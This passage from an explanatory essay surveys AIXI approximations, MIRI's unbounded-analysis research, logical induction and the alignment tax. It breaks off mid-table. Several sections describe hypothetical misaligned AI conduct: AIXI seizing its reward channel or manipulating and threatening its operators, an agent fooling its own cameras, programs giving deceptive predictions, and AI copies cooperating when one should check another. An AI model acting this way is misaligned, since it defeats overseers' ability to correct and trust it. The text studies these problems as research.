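*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2010) gave up universality to get a program that runs on an ordinary workstation. It replaced both parts of the AIXI rule: the mixture of all programs and the complete search through possible futures.

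The agent uses context trees instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit of data from the last few bits. For example, it might give a 1 a 30% chance after any history ending in 10, and a different chance after any history ending in 11. Each tree learns these percentages by counting how often a 1 has followed each ending. Trees with more and longer branches are more complex and get less weight, so the agent still favors simplicity, as Solomonoff induction does.

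Limiting the agent to context trees is a lossy approximation, since most programs don't behave like any small tree. The number of possible trees grows extremely fast with the number of bits they can look back. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits and about 210 billion for six bits, and the experiments used between 32 and 96. Context tree weighting, a method from 1995, computes the exact average over all of these trees without listing them. It stores one large tree with a single number at each branching point. Half of that number comes from treating all histories that reach the point alike, and half from splitting them according to one earlier bit. A new bit of data affects only the points along one path, so a tree that looks back 96 bits needs about 97 updates.

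The agent also replaces complete planning with sampled search. In the version of tic-tac-toe that Veness and colleagues set up, a complete search through nine moves would involve more than 10^47 sequences of actions and observations. Monte Carlo tree search instead simulates a limited number of futures. Each simulation follows the most promising branches found so far, with some allowance for those rarely tried. It then adds one new branch, chooses random actions up to the planning horizon, and uses the total reward to update the estimates along that path. These estimates would converge to the values from a complete search if the number of samples were unlimited, but they may be wrong after a few hundred or a few thousand.

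Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. One of them, Tiger, shows why planning helps. Gold is behind one door and a tiger is behind the other. Opening the gold's door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the door where it didn't hear the tiger loses 6.5 points on average, but this becomes a gain of about 6.7 if it listens twice and hears the tiger behind the same door both times. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair and has to stand up before opening a door, but it can hear the tiger only while sitting.

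For eight of the games, Veness and colleagues report what the agent needed to play at or near the best possible level.

| Game | Steps of experience | Imagined futures per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
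| Tic-tac-toe, against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker, which uses three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent could see only what was near it or in a direct line. The game has about 10^60 possible states, and nobody knows the best way to play it. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts when a power pill had made them vulnerable.

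The agent matched or beat two rival learning programs in every comparison, but the games were easy. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much cruder planner that carefully evaluates only the next action, the results were about the same in most games. The only large exception was Extended Tiger, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

The agent's guarantee is much narrower than AIXI's. Given enough time, its average reward should approach the best possible in worlds that meet three conditions: what happens next depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, the rules never change, and no action permanently closes off any possibility. Its designers admit that the argument for this is not completely rigorous. The argument also assumes unlimited sampling. The agent they tested looked at most 12 steps ahead, and it had to try random actions while learning because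 full planning under uncertainty took too much computation. They thought it unrealistic to expect this version to cope with real images or sound.

The third condition is the most troublesome for alignment because it excludes every world in which an agent can do irreversible damage, where a guarantee would be most valuable.

### Getting reward is not the same as doing what people want

Even if someone could run AIXI, it would not be aligned in Christiano's sense, because it tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. Its operators may send high numbers when they are pleased, but nothing else in its objective favours pleasing them. If it can take control of the channel, it can give itself the maximum reward at every step.

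If honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step and the reward channel can carry at most 1, then over 1,000 steps honest work earns 800 and a captured channel yields 1,000. AIXI would attempt the capture if it estimated the chance of success at more than 80%, even if failure meant no reward. A more accurate model of the world would only improve that estimate.

Hutter saw the problem in 2003. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that this would be true of any intelligence superior to ours. Where the reward serves the agent's survival and there are no people to manipulate, he thought AIXI might tamper with its reward directly but would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering would not help it survive. This seems too optimistic. AIXI values survival only because it has to survive to collect later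 rewards. If it could capture the channel and also keep its hardware running, it would have no reason to resist. (MIRI counts it in AIXI's favour that writing the agent down makes this kind of misalignment easy to see.)

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward channel with a utility function, which assigns a value to each whole history of actions and observations. The function has to be continuous for a best policy to exist, which roughly means that two histories must have nearly the same value if they agree for long enough. This removes the reward signal that AIXI would try to seize, but somebody still has to write the function. The function would also score what the agent observes, so an agent that controlled its own cameras could show itself whatever scored well.

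AIXI therefore solves the problem of earning reward in an unknown world, given unlimited computing. Nobody has shown how to turn it into a solution to alignment, even with unlimited computing. The alignment tax on an AIXI-like agent can't be estimated because there is no aligned version to compare it with.

### A world with AIXI in it

AIXI considers only worlds that a program could compute. Because AIXI is itself uncomputable, this leaves out every world that contains an AIXI, including its own. It therefore can't represent the computer it runs on as the thing that makes its decisions. Monte Carlo AIXI is computable but has much the same problem in practice, because no context tree that looks back 96 bits could describe a workstation running it.

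*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a team at Google published with Hutter in November 2025, describes an agent that considers possible universes, each of which includes the agent, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. AIXI, by contrast, considers possible environments and treats its own choices as coming from outside them.

This is circular, because the agent's prediction depends on what it will do, which depends on its prediction. The framework handles this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. When either definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random, with probabilities chosen to keep its answers consistent. With such an oracle, universal agents can include one another among the possibilities they consider, and their predictions of one another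 can all be correct.

The change affects behaviour as well as prediction. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because it gets more by defecting whatever the other does. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence that its copy will choose the same. It then expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

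This is progress, but it doesn't reduce the computation the agent needs, since a reflective oracle is itself incomputable. Operators also don't always want copies of an AI system to cooperate, especially if one copy is supposed to check another's work.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed a different part of AIXI, its modeling of the world and search through possible futures. For each available action, their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward it will collect over a set number of steps. It learns to predict this from its record of past actions and the rewards that followed. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fraction of the time, when it acts at random.

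AIQI has a guarantee that AIXI lacks. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result that for any agent that never acts at random, including AIXI, there are environments where it keeps falling almost 0.25 short of the best achievable value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that AIQI, with suitable settings, eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value. The proof assumes that the true pattern of rewards is among the possibilities AIQI considers. That pattern depends on AIQI's own behaviour, which creates the same circularity as before, so Kim and Lee also turn to a reflective oracle.

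AIQI avoids the computation that planning requires, but it still has to average over an enormous class of predictors. Its guarantee is also relative to the best that any agent could do from its current position. If a random action destroys everything of value, AIQI may count as optimal afterwards, because no better outcome remains possible.

### Does the theory guide practice?

Hutter has long argued that AIXI should serve as a "gold standard" for practical programs, as minimax does for chess programs. In this view, AIXI reduces the problem of AI to a question of computing, and stating a problem exactly is often a large step toward solving it. Veness and colleagues make a similar case and offer their agent as evidence. Two parts of their formula required too much computation, so they looked for a feasible substitute for each.

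Their agent supports the argument only modestly, because both substitutes came from other fields. Researchers in data compression had developed context tree weighting, and the search method had already worked well in programs that play Go. AIXI provided a reason to combine them and a way to describe what the combination approximates.

Genewein and colleagues apply the argument to today's language models. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a word takes fewer bits to record when the model gave it a higher probability. Training a large model to predict much of the internet can therefore be seen as a limited form of Solomonoff induction. Theoretical work since 2023 suggests that a good enough predictor could also do most of AIXI's planning. These results give some reason to think that training large predictors, then adding search and reinforcement learning, could make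 considerable progress toward an ideal agent.

But that explanation came after the success it explains. Genewein and colleagues say that universal AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI, and that deriving practical algorithms that scale "remains elusive". They add that brute-force versions of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing for steady gains in intelligence, which agrees with the two bits a year for AIXItl. In their account, simply adding computing to a brute-force search fails in almost every field beyond toy problems, and progress comes from making the search more efficient. They think someone may well build a superintelligent system before anyone connects the theory with the practice.

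## Alignment research that assumed unlimited computing, 2013 to 2024

AIXI is an exact solution to the problem of earning reward, but nobody has a comparable solution to alignment. From about 2013, MIRI tried to find one by a method it called unbounded analysis. Its researchers looked for parts of the problem that they couldn't solve even with unlimited computing, and tried to write down exact solutions to those parts.

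### Why start with a computer that cannot exist?

Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's 2015 essay on its approach, wanted theory because he didn't think testing would be enough. He describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One resulting circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It would have been useless in a room without a computer, and testing in a simulation without radio waves would never have revealed this. Soares expected much worse surprises from searches that were smarter than people.

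That is a reason to understand how a system works, but not to imagine unlimited computing. Soares justifies that assumption by asking whether a programmer could write the program for a computer the size of Jupiter. If so, the programmer only has to reduce the computing it needs; if not, the programmer doesn't yet know what the program is supposed to do.

By this test, computer vision was already solved in principle in 2015. If an indestructible box displayed pictures with questions about them and scored the answers, a bounded version of AIXI would get very good at answering, though it would need an absurd amount of computing. The box has to be indestructible because the agent might otherwise break it open and change the scores.

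| Problem | Did anyone have a brute-force solution in 2015? |
|---|---|
| Perfect chess | Yes, searching the whole game tree |
| Answering questions about pictures | Yes, if nobody can tamper with the scoring |
| Earning reward in an unknown environment | Roughly, with a bounded version of AIXI |
| Making as much diamond as possible | No |
| Building a more capable successor that one has good reason to trust | No |
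| Judging how likely an unproved mathematical statement is to be true | Not a satisfactory one |

Soares saw deep learning as a powerful tool for problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force. He wanted MIRI to work on problems that people did not know how to solve even by brute force, especially those that few would take up in the ordinary course of AI research.

### A machine that makes diamonds

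The diamond problem leaves out everything that is controversial about human values. The machine has a Jupiter-sized computer, access to the internet, and some robotic factories and laboratories. Its only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares breaks the task into three steps:

1. Use observations to build a model of the world.
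2. Use the model to predict what would happen under each possible plan.
3. Rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain, and carry out the best plan.

The first step is already a problem. A search like Solomonoff's can find programs that reproduce everything the machine's cameras have seen, but it doesn't identify which part of those programs' memory represents carbon. Suppose plan A would make 100 tonnes of diamond where the cameras can't see it, while plan B would put a convincing picture of 1,000 tonnes in front of them. If the machine can compare only the predicted camera images, it will choose B. To choose A, it has to count the diamond represented inside its model.

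A programmer could require every model to include a list of atoms. A short function could then count diamond by checking each carbon atom's neighbours. But if the machine discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and replaces its model with one that lists only those particles, the function will find no atoms and return zero for every plan. The machine will then have no reason to prefer one plan to another.

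The programmer could add a rule that a nucleus with six protons counts as carbon. This would work until the machine discovered physics that the programmer didn't know about. The machine needs a general way to carry the idea of diamond from any model to a better one. Nobody knew how to write that part, even for a program with unlimited computing. Soares thought the second and third steps were unsolved too, though he said less about them.

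One way around the difficulty is to have a person press a reward button whenever the machine does something useful for making diamonds. The machine then has to recognise only the button's signal, which a programmer can specify in advance. But this makes the machine an agent like AIXI, which would try to control the button rather than make diamonds.

### How the method can go wrong

Researchers cannot run a program that needs unlimited computing to find its mistakes. They can also easily believe they have written a program when they have not.

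Somebody could define the ideal chess program as the one that always plays the move with the greatest goodness, G, and then prove theorems about G. Without a procedure for calculating G, this doesn't help anyone write a chess program. The same mistake is harder to spot in alignment. Suppose a researcher worries that AIXI might damage its own hardware, and adds a term, U, to AIXI's formula to represent the value of all such damage. The formula looks complete, but it gives no way to calculate U, which is the whole problem. Trying to write the code would expose this, because the programmer wouldn't know how to implement U.

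A second mistake is to let the assumption of unlimited computing remove the difficulty the research was meant to study. MIRI's work on agents that build their own successors shows how this can happen.

### Agents that build their successors

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals. These successors approve similar successors in turn, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An AI system that rewrites its own code would need something like this property to keep its goals.

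An agent that checks its proposed successor by simulating it exactly, and approves it if the results are good, has to be larger than the successor. If the first agent has 1,000 units of memory and each successor must have at least one unit less, the line ends within 1,000 generations, and every generation is weaker than the one before. To improve itself, an agent has to build a successor more capable than it is, so it can't foresee everything the successor will do. Exact simulation seems like an easy solution under unlimited computing because that assumption removes this problem.

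The remedy is to make the missing difficulty an explicit requirement: the agent has to approve its successor by general reasoning, without knowing each of its actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that act only when they have proved that an action serves their goal. Such an agent might reason about a successor built on the same principle as follows:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action serves the goal.
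2. Anything the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will serve the goal.

The second line is a problem because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. The theorem says that if a system of axioms can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, it can already prove P itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every P would therefore prove every statement, including "0 = 1". To avoid this, the agent can trust only a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, which can trust only a successor with weaker axioms still. Each generation is weaker than the last, as with exact simulation, but the cause here is logic rather than a shortage of memory, so the problem arises even when computing is assumed to be unlimited.

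It is less clear whether the difficulty matters for real AI systems. A comment in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* concedes that the research's usefulness for building safe AI is "neither obvious nor certain", and that people able to build AI might resolve the difficulty as a side effect of other work. The comment defends the research by saying that precisely stated difficulties are rare, and that errors are easier to catch in a proof than in a verbal argument because a proof either works or doesn't. An internal review published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy attributes to MIRI the stronger assumption that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct robust reasoning in practice, but a reply in the same document says this doesn't quite capture MIRI's view.

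According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. So at least part of the obstacle came from choosing to study agents that insist on proof.

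On the other hand, Löb's theorem doesn't depend on unlimited computing. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announces a paper in which Andrew Critch proves a version for reasoners with limited resources and applies it to programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If k is large enough, two copies of this program will both find such a proof and cooperate. However, finding the proof by trying every string of k symbols would still take exponential time.

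### Logical induction: betting on mathematics

An agent that can't prove its successor's reasoning is sound might still judge that it probably is. But standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics, so a reasoner that followed it perfectly would know every digit of π without calculating anything. Suppose you have a program that computes the 87,653rd digit, and you haven't run it. You might reasonably give a 10% probability to the digit being 7. But the theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 7, that fact follows from basic arithmetic, so you must be as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

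*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements long before anyone has proved or disproved them. The algorithm treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Every day, a slow theorem prover outputs more theorems, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell.

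Each trader is a program that must compute its trades for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader could buy one share a day, risking a limited amount until the statement was proved and then making 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the prover has shown that at least one of two statements is true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each together cost $5 and are worth at least $10. To avoid being exploited, the market has to learn to correct both kinds of mistake.

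The algorithm keeps the traders from winning in four steps:

1. List all the efficient trading programs and bring more of them into the market each day.
2. Give each trader a budget, so that it can't go on betting after losing it.
3. Combine all their trades into those of one large trader, with less weight on traders further down the list.
4. Set prices so that the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

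The combined trader's gains therefore add up to less than a dollar over all time. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it makes a fixed fraction of that trader's bets and its other losses are limited. Since the combined trader can't exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

For example, suppose two traders trade shares in one statement at a price of p dollars. The first has a weight of 1/2 and buys 0.8 − p shares, and the second has a weight of 1/4 and buys 0.4 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. At a price of about 67 cents, the first buys one fifteenth of a share after weighting and the second sells the same amount, so the combined trader does nothing. This price is between 80 and 40 cents, the prices at which the first and second traders would each stop trading, and it is closer to 80 cents because the first trader has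 more weight. A trader that keeps losing will reach its budget limit and have less influence on later prices.

Traders must also change their orders gradually as prices change. The statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" shows why. If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and buyers profit; otherwise it is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no stable price, but one that switches gradually has some price at which it does neither. A logical inductor's prices for statements like this one end up very close to 50 cents, and no efficient method can predict which side they will fall on.

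### What logical induction guarantees, and how long it takes

Many guarantees follow from the rule against exploitation. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does, and confirming its nth output takes 10^(n−1) days. The prover won't confirm the 20th case until day 10^19, but a logical inductor that has learned the pattern by day 20 will give that case a high probability that day. If the digits of π are too hard to predict, the inductor learns to give about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is 7. Once it has run long enough, it also gives a statement a probability of about 95% or more, conditional on its future self being more than 95% confident in that statement. The Löbian obstacle stops proof-based agents from trusting similar reasoners in this way.

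Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they and earlier writers wanted in a reasoner uncertain about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of these properties: a program can run it, and efficient traders can't exploit it. They found that ten more followed. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Garrabrant had been trying to combine the ability to recognise patterns in what is provable with the ability to estimate frequencies. Each was fairly easy to achieve separately, but the simple algorithms for them seemed incompatible. Aaronson called the result a "major 130-page paper" in *Stuff That's Happened*.

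Logical induction succeeds only in theory. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use, and describe their running time as "abysmal". They give no formula for the running time of their own algorithm, which they call "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and possible prices.

The algorithm finds its prices by trying possible price lists until one works. With 60 statements priced to the nearest cent, there are about 10^120 possible lists, which is roughly the maximum number of operations the universe can have performed. As the days go by, the real algorithm needs finer prices than that and many more statements.

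Even with unlimited computing, nobody could calculate in general how long to wait for good answers. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem, a deadline after which its price would stay above 99 cents, another after which it would stay above 99.9 cents, and so on. The price of a statement without a proof never approaches $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A program could then determine whether any given statement was a theorem by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. No program can do that for every statement, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

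Logical induction meets Leike and Hutter's requirement that a real machine be able to at least approach the ideal. A program can calculate each day's prices exactly, whereas Solomonoff induction can only be approximated. But the guarantees hold only eventually, or in the limit, so someone who stopped the algorithm on a particular day wouldn't know how far to trust its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a smaller version for a limited subject, with a collection of very fast traders and approximate methods for finding the prices. This would be a lossy approximation, and experiments would have to show how reliable it is. The algorithm also has no way to prioritize a question that matters for a decision. It produces its theories "by sheer brute force", as they put it, going through every efficient method of detecting patterns.

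Logical induction could still be useful for alignment as a model of people. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what someone wants by watching them play chess, and the person makes a losing move. If the system assumes that people see every consequence of what they know, it may conclude that the person wanted to lose. MIRI suggests using logical induction to model a player who wants to win but hasn't worked out where the move leads. This would be a way to think about what people want when they make mistakes, but not yet a way to build a system that infers it with less computing.

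### Cannell's objection

In the comments on MIRI's 2015 essay, Jacob Cannell argued that the whole approach reflected an outdated kind of computer science, which looks for exact answers. He thought modern AI was more like computer graphics, where programmers combine many approximations with different strengths and weaknesses, judge them by experiment, and rarely try to prove that one is better than another.

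Cannell also thought that unlimited computing could make a problem harder to think about. A machine with unlimited computing might predict the world into the distant future, where the possibilities multiply, and its designers would then have to say how good each one was. He proposed starting with a small model and letting the machine's knowledge and values grow together, as they do in children. He suggested testing perhaps a hundred childlike AI systems long before any became superintelligent, and copying the safest designs as the population grew.

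Soares replied that he wasn't looking for perfect answers, and that even AIXI can never be certain what its environment is. He also pointed out that anyone with too much computing can leave some of it unused. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, objected that even if extra computing didn't make the problem harder, assuming it was available could "direct your attention towards wrong parts of the search space".

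Sotala's example was the diamond-maker, whose model might stop containing atoms. He suspected that this problem arises only because AIXI has enough computing to use one complete model for everything. A limited machine would keep several models, using a coarse one most of the time and a detailed one when the added precision was worth the extra computing. Its designers would have to make sure that the right pattern of particles in the detailed model counted as carbon in the coarse one. Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this anyway, because a machine could hardly be generally intelligent without a solution.

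That changes the diamond problem but doesn't fully remove it. Somebody still has to ensure that the connection between the models is correct, especially when the machine builds a model that its designers don't understand. A machine could also connect its models well enough to be very capable while using a concept of diamond that differs slightly from its designers' concept. But people can study Sotala's version of the problem in real systems, unlike the original.

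Soares then gave the example of expert systems, which programmers built in the 1970s to reason from large collections of handwritten facts and rules. Those programmers could have said that the world was too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, with rules for updating them on evidence. In Soares's account, "a whole class of ad-hoc solutions were superseded", and he thought AI was still missing other ideas of this importance.

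Cannell accepted that the models were an important theoretical advance but disputed how much effect they had. He recalled that they quickly replaced or supplemented expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. Handwritten systems remained dominant for decades in robotics, vision, speech recognition and much else, until neural networks began to replace them.

Later events favour Cannell's view of how people would build capable AI. Soares had imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI system built its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the method, rather than say it was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". A programmer in 2026 would say something much closer to the second answer.

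They are less helpful on alignment. Eli Sennesh, a commenter, replied to Cannell's testing plan that a safety result for a small system is useful only if it still holds when the system gets more resources. Cannell answered that researchers could keep checking as they scaled the systems up, and that this might be the best anyone could do. That is sensible if failures show up while they are still small, but it doesn't address Soares's worry about the radio circuit, which would have passed its tests as long as the computer stayed on.

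### Wentworth's defence and the malign prior

John Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, defended the method by comparing it to planning a road trip. A driver going from New York to Los Angeles doesn't plan the route around petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but the driver of an electric car may have to plan around charging stations. Wentworth argues that computing and data are becoming abundant, so researchers should treat them like petrol stations and plan around the problems that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Because a machine with enough computing and data could make excellent predictions, he asks what would still go wrong if its predictions were as good as possible. The diamond-maker fits this test, since even perfect predictions of camera images wouldn't show where the diamond is.

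John Maxwell objected in the comments that some failures may appear only at the limit. His example was the malign universal prior, a possible problem with Solomonoff induction. Some of the programs it considers simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If those beings worked out that someone was using their universe's output to make predictions, they could make the output correct until an important decision depended on it, and wrong after that.

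Suppose the shortest honest program that fits the data is 1,000 bits long, and a dishonest program containing such beings is 990 bits long. The dishonest program could be shorter because simple physical laws can produce complicated beings. It gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight, and more data won't change that ratio as long as both programs predict correctly. Monte Carlo AIXI doesn't have this problem, because a civilisation couldn't fit into one of its context trees. Maxwell thought the important question was whether the problem was specific to this way of weighting programs or would develop in every learning method as it was scaled up.

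Wentworth replied that his method is problem relaxation, which means removing a constraint, solving the easier problem, and using the answer as a guide to the original. Any solution that works with limited computing also works with unlimited computing, so the relaxed problem can't be harder. Researchers may use Solomonoff induction, but they don't have to. If they can avoid malign programs by using something else, the malign prior is an easy problem, but it is a good candidate for a hard one if they can't find any solution even with unlimited computing.

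Wentworth is right about which solutions exist, but his reply addresses only Maxwell's objection, not Sotala's, which was about where researchers look. Someone who assumes unlimited computing will naturally think of Solomonoff induction, and may spend years repairing faults that a practical method would not have. A solution to the relaxed problem may also be no use as a guide to a practical one, as with the agent that simulates its successor. Donald Hobson, another commenter, gave a more practical reason to begin with unlimited computing. Good algorithms often behave simply under that assumption, and the simple version is easier to find. Brute-force search, for instance, is easier to think of than the method programmers use to train neural networks.

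### MIRI changes course

MIRI had begun to move toward practice before this exchange. In 2017, it took on new projects that relied much more on hands-on programming, while some of its researchers continued the theoretical work. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced a change of course. In it, Soares, by then executive director, wrote that the directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed" because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main work.

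This was about the projects that MIRI had started in 2017, though people sometimes take it as a verdict on unbounded analysis. Work on embedded agents and related theory continued. The public research that MIRI found most interesting that year was also theoretical: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, which describes how one might divide a world into an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for agents that can't represent their whole world.

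Yet MIRI's reason for changing course applies to the theory too. MIRI described alignment research as working under a deadline, under which researchers should give up any line of work that is going too slowly to affect the first generally intelligent systems and look for something that might. By 2022, Soares and Yudkowsky regarded their past alignment research as a failure, and neither was focusing on any of MIRI's ongoing projects. They thought the work was producing results, but too slowly given how soon they expected powerful AI.

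This judgment depends on MIRI's forecast of how much time was left, as well as on the quality of the research. Chess programmers had 47 years to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, and the wait did no harm. MIRI didn't expect to have nearly that long. In 2023 it made government policy one of its main objectives, hoping that regulation could delay superhuman AI systems that nobody knew how to align.

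## How the alignment tax was named and divided, 2017 to 2026

MIRI gave up much of its research because it expected powerful AI to arrive before alignment was ready. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in a 2017 essay that an aligned AI system would take at least 50% or two years longer to build than an unaligned one, whichever is less. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* dates the essay to 22 February of that year, before the tax had its present name.

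### Half as long again, or two years

Yudkowsky compares two imaginary projects that know the same things about making AI capable and have similar amounts of computing. One builds an aligned system, hurrying where it can but taking enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. His claim is about serial time, the time taken by steps that have to follow one another, which hiring more people doesn't shorten.

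The minimum delay is half the time the careless project takes or two years, whichever is shorter, so it stops growing once the careless project takes four years. The careful project therefore takes at least three years if the careless one takes two, and at least twelve if the careless one takes ten. A careful project that takes this minimum extra time might still fail almost three times in four.

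Some of the extra time would go into building things that the careless project doesn't need, such as a separate AI system to inspect the main one. The careful project would also test for longer, wait for people to approve important steps, and stop to investigate surprises. And it would have to strengthen every part of the system, because nobody knows beforehand which part will fail. If the engineers of the Space Shuttle had known that the O-rings would fail, they could have reinforced only those.

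Most of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from other kinds of engineering. Engineers do far more checking and testing when they build a space probe that nobody can correct after launch. NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects at, by his figure, 100 times the usual cost per line. He thinks the developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, probably spent much more than 50% extra time on each function. Surgeons could also work faster if it were acceptable to kill one patient in ten.

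Several of these examples are about money rather than time, and the numbers are mostly Yudkowsky's own impressions. The baseline is a more serious concern. He remarks that most of the cost of a rocket goes into making sure it doesn't explode, but a builder in a hurry has to pay that cost too, because an exploding rocket is useless. The same would be true of AI if unaligned systems were too unreliable to use. Alignment delays a careful project relative to a careless one only where it prevents failures that a careless developer can ignore, perhaps because they happen after the product has sold or because other people suffer the damage. Some of the worst failures could be of this kind, but the rocket example doesn't show how much of the work a careless AI project could skip.

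### Paying the tax and reducing it

According to Wiktionary, the first recorded use of the term "alignment tax" was in a talk Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. He credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had compared completion dates, while Christiano's tax covers any gap between an AI system that is robustly trying to do what he wants and one that is as competent as possible.

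Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it means persuading companies and governments to accept the tax, or arranging for them to accept it together. Reducing it means doing technical research. Researchers can improve kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs people can read, until they compete with other kinds. Or they can find ways to align AI built with the methods developers already use.

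Suppose there are two methods for building a system with a given level of ability, with these costs in millions of dollars:

| Method | Unaligned system | Aligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 100 | 300 |
| Readable | 180 | 200 |

The cheapest aligned system is the readable one, which costs 200. A developer who doesn't care about alignment will use the opaque method, which costs 100, so the tax is 100. Only 20 of that comes from aligning the readable system. If researchers improve the readable method until its aligned version costs 130, the tax falls to 30. If they instead learn to align the opaque method for a total of 120, it falls to 20.

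Christiano said the first of these approaches described MIRI's view. MIRI wanted to understand AI well enough to build a kind that would be easier to align, while his own work concentrated on making machine learning alignable. MIRI's approach has since become harder to make competitive, because a readable method now has to catch up with large neural networks, which are opaque but much more capable.

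In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah points out that the alignment tax applies only to alignment, which Christiano separates from making AI competent and from coping with its effects on society. Shah expects that coping with those effects will also take extra work, some of which may not be technical.

### Three ways to lose a competition

A single number for the tax can leave out what matters in a particular competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates how well an AI system performs (performance-competitiveness), how much it costs to build and run (cost-competitiveness), and how soon it is ready (date-competitiveness). Kokotajlo describes three possible futures in which these matter to different degrees.

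In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the first system to reach a certain level improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that arrives 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy during several decades. A few months' delay hardly matters there, but cheaper and better designs will eventually dominate. In his last example, powerful factions spend a decade in political manoeuvring, and having the cleverest AI advisers matters much more than having cheap ones.

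An alignment method can therefore be practical in one future and impractical in another. For example, training a state-of-the-art system to have human values might sacrifice little performance but take a long time to get right, so it would suit the gradual future better than the sudden one. Kokotajlo worries that in a long and intense competition on cost and performance, at least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by doing things that aligned systems refuse to. If the competition is mainly about speed, there may be no time for alignment at all. He suggests hoping for something between these two cases.

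Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides the costs in a similar way, but compares a system with an unaligned version of itself instead of with every competitor. Leike had worked with Hutter on AIXI and was by then doing alignment research at OpenAI.

| Tax | What it counts | Leike's example |
|---|---|---|
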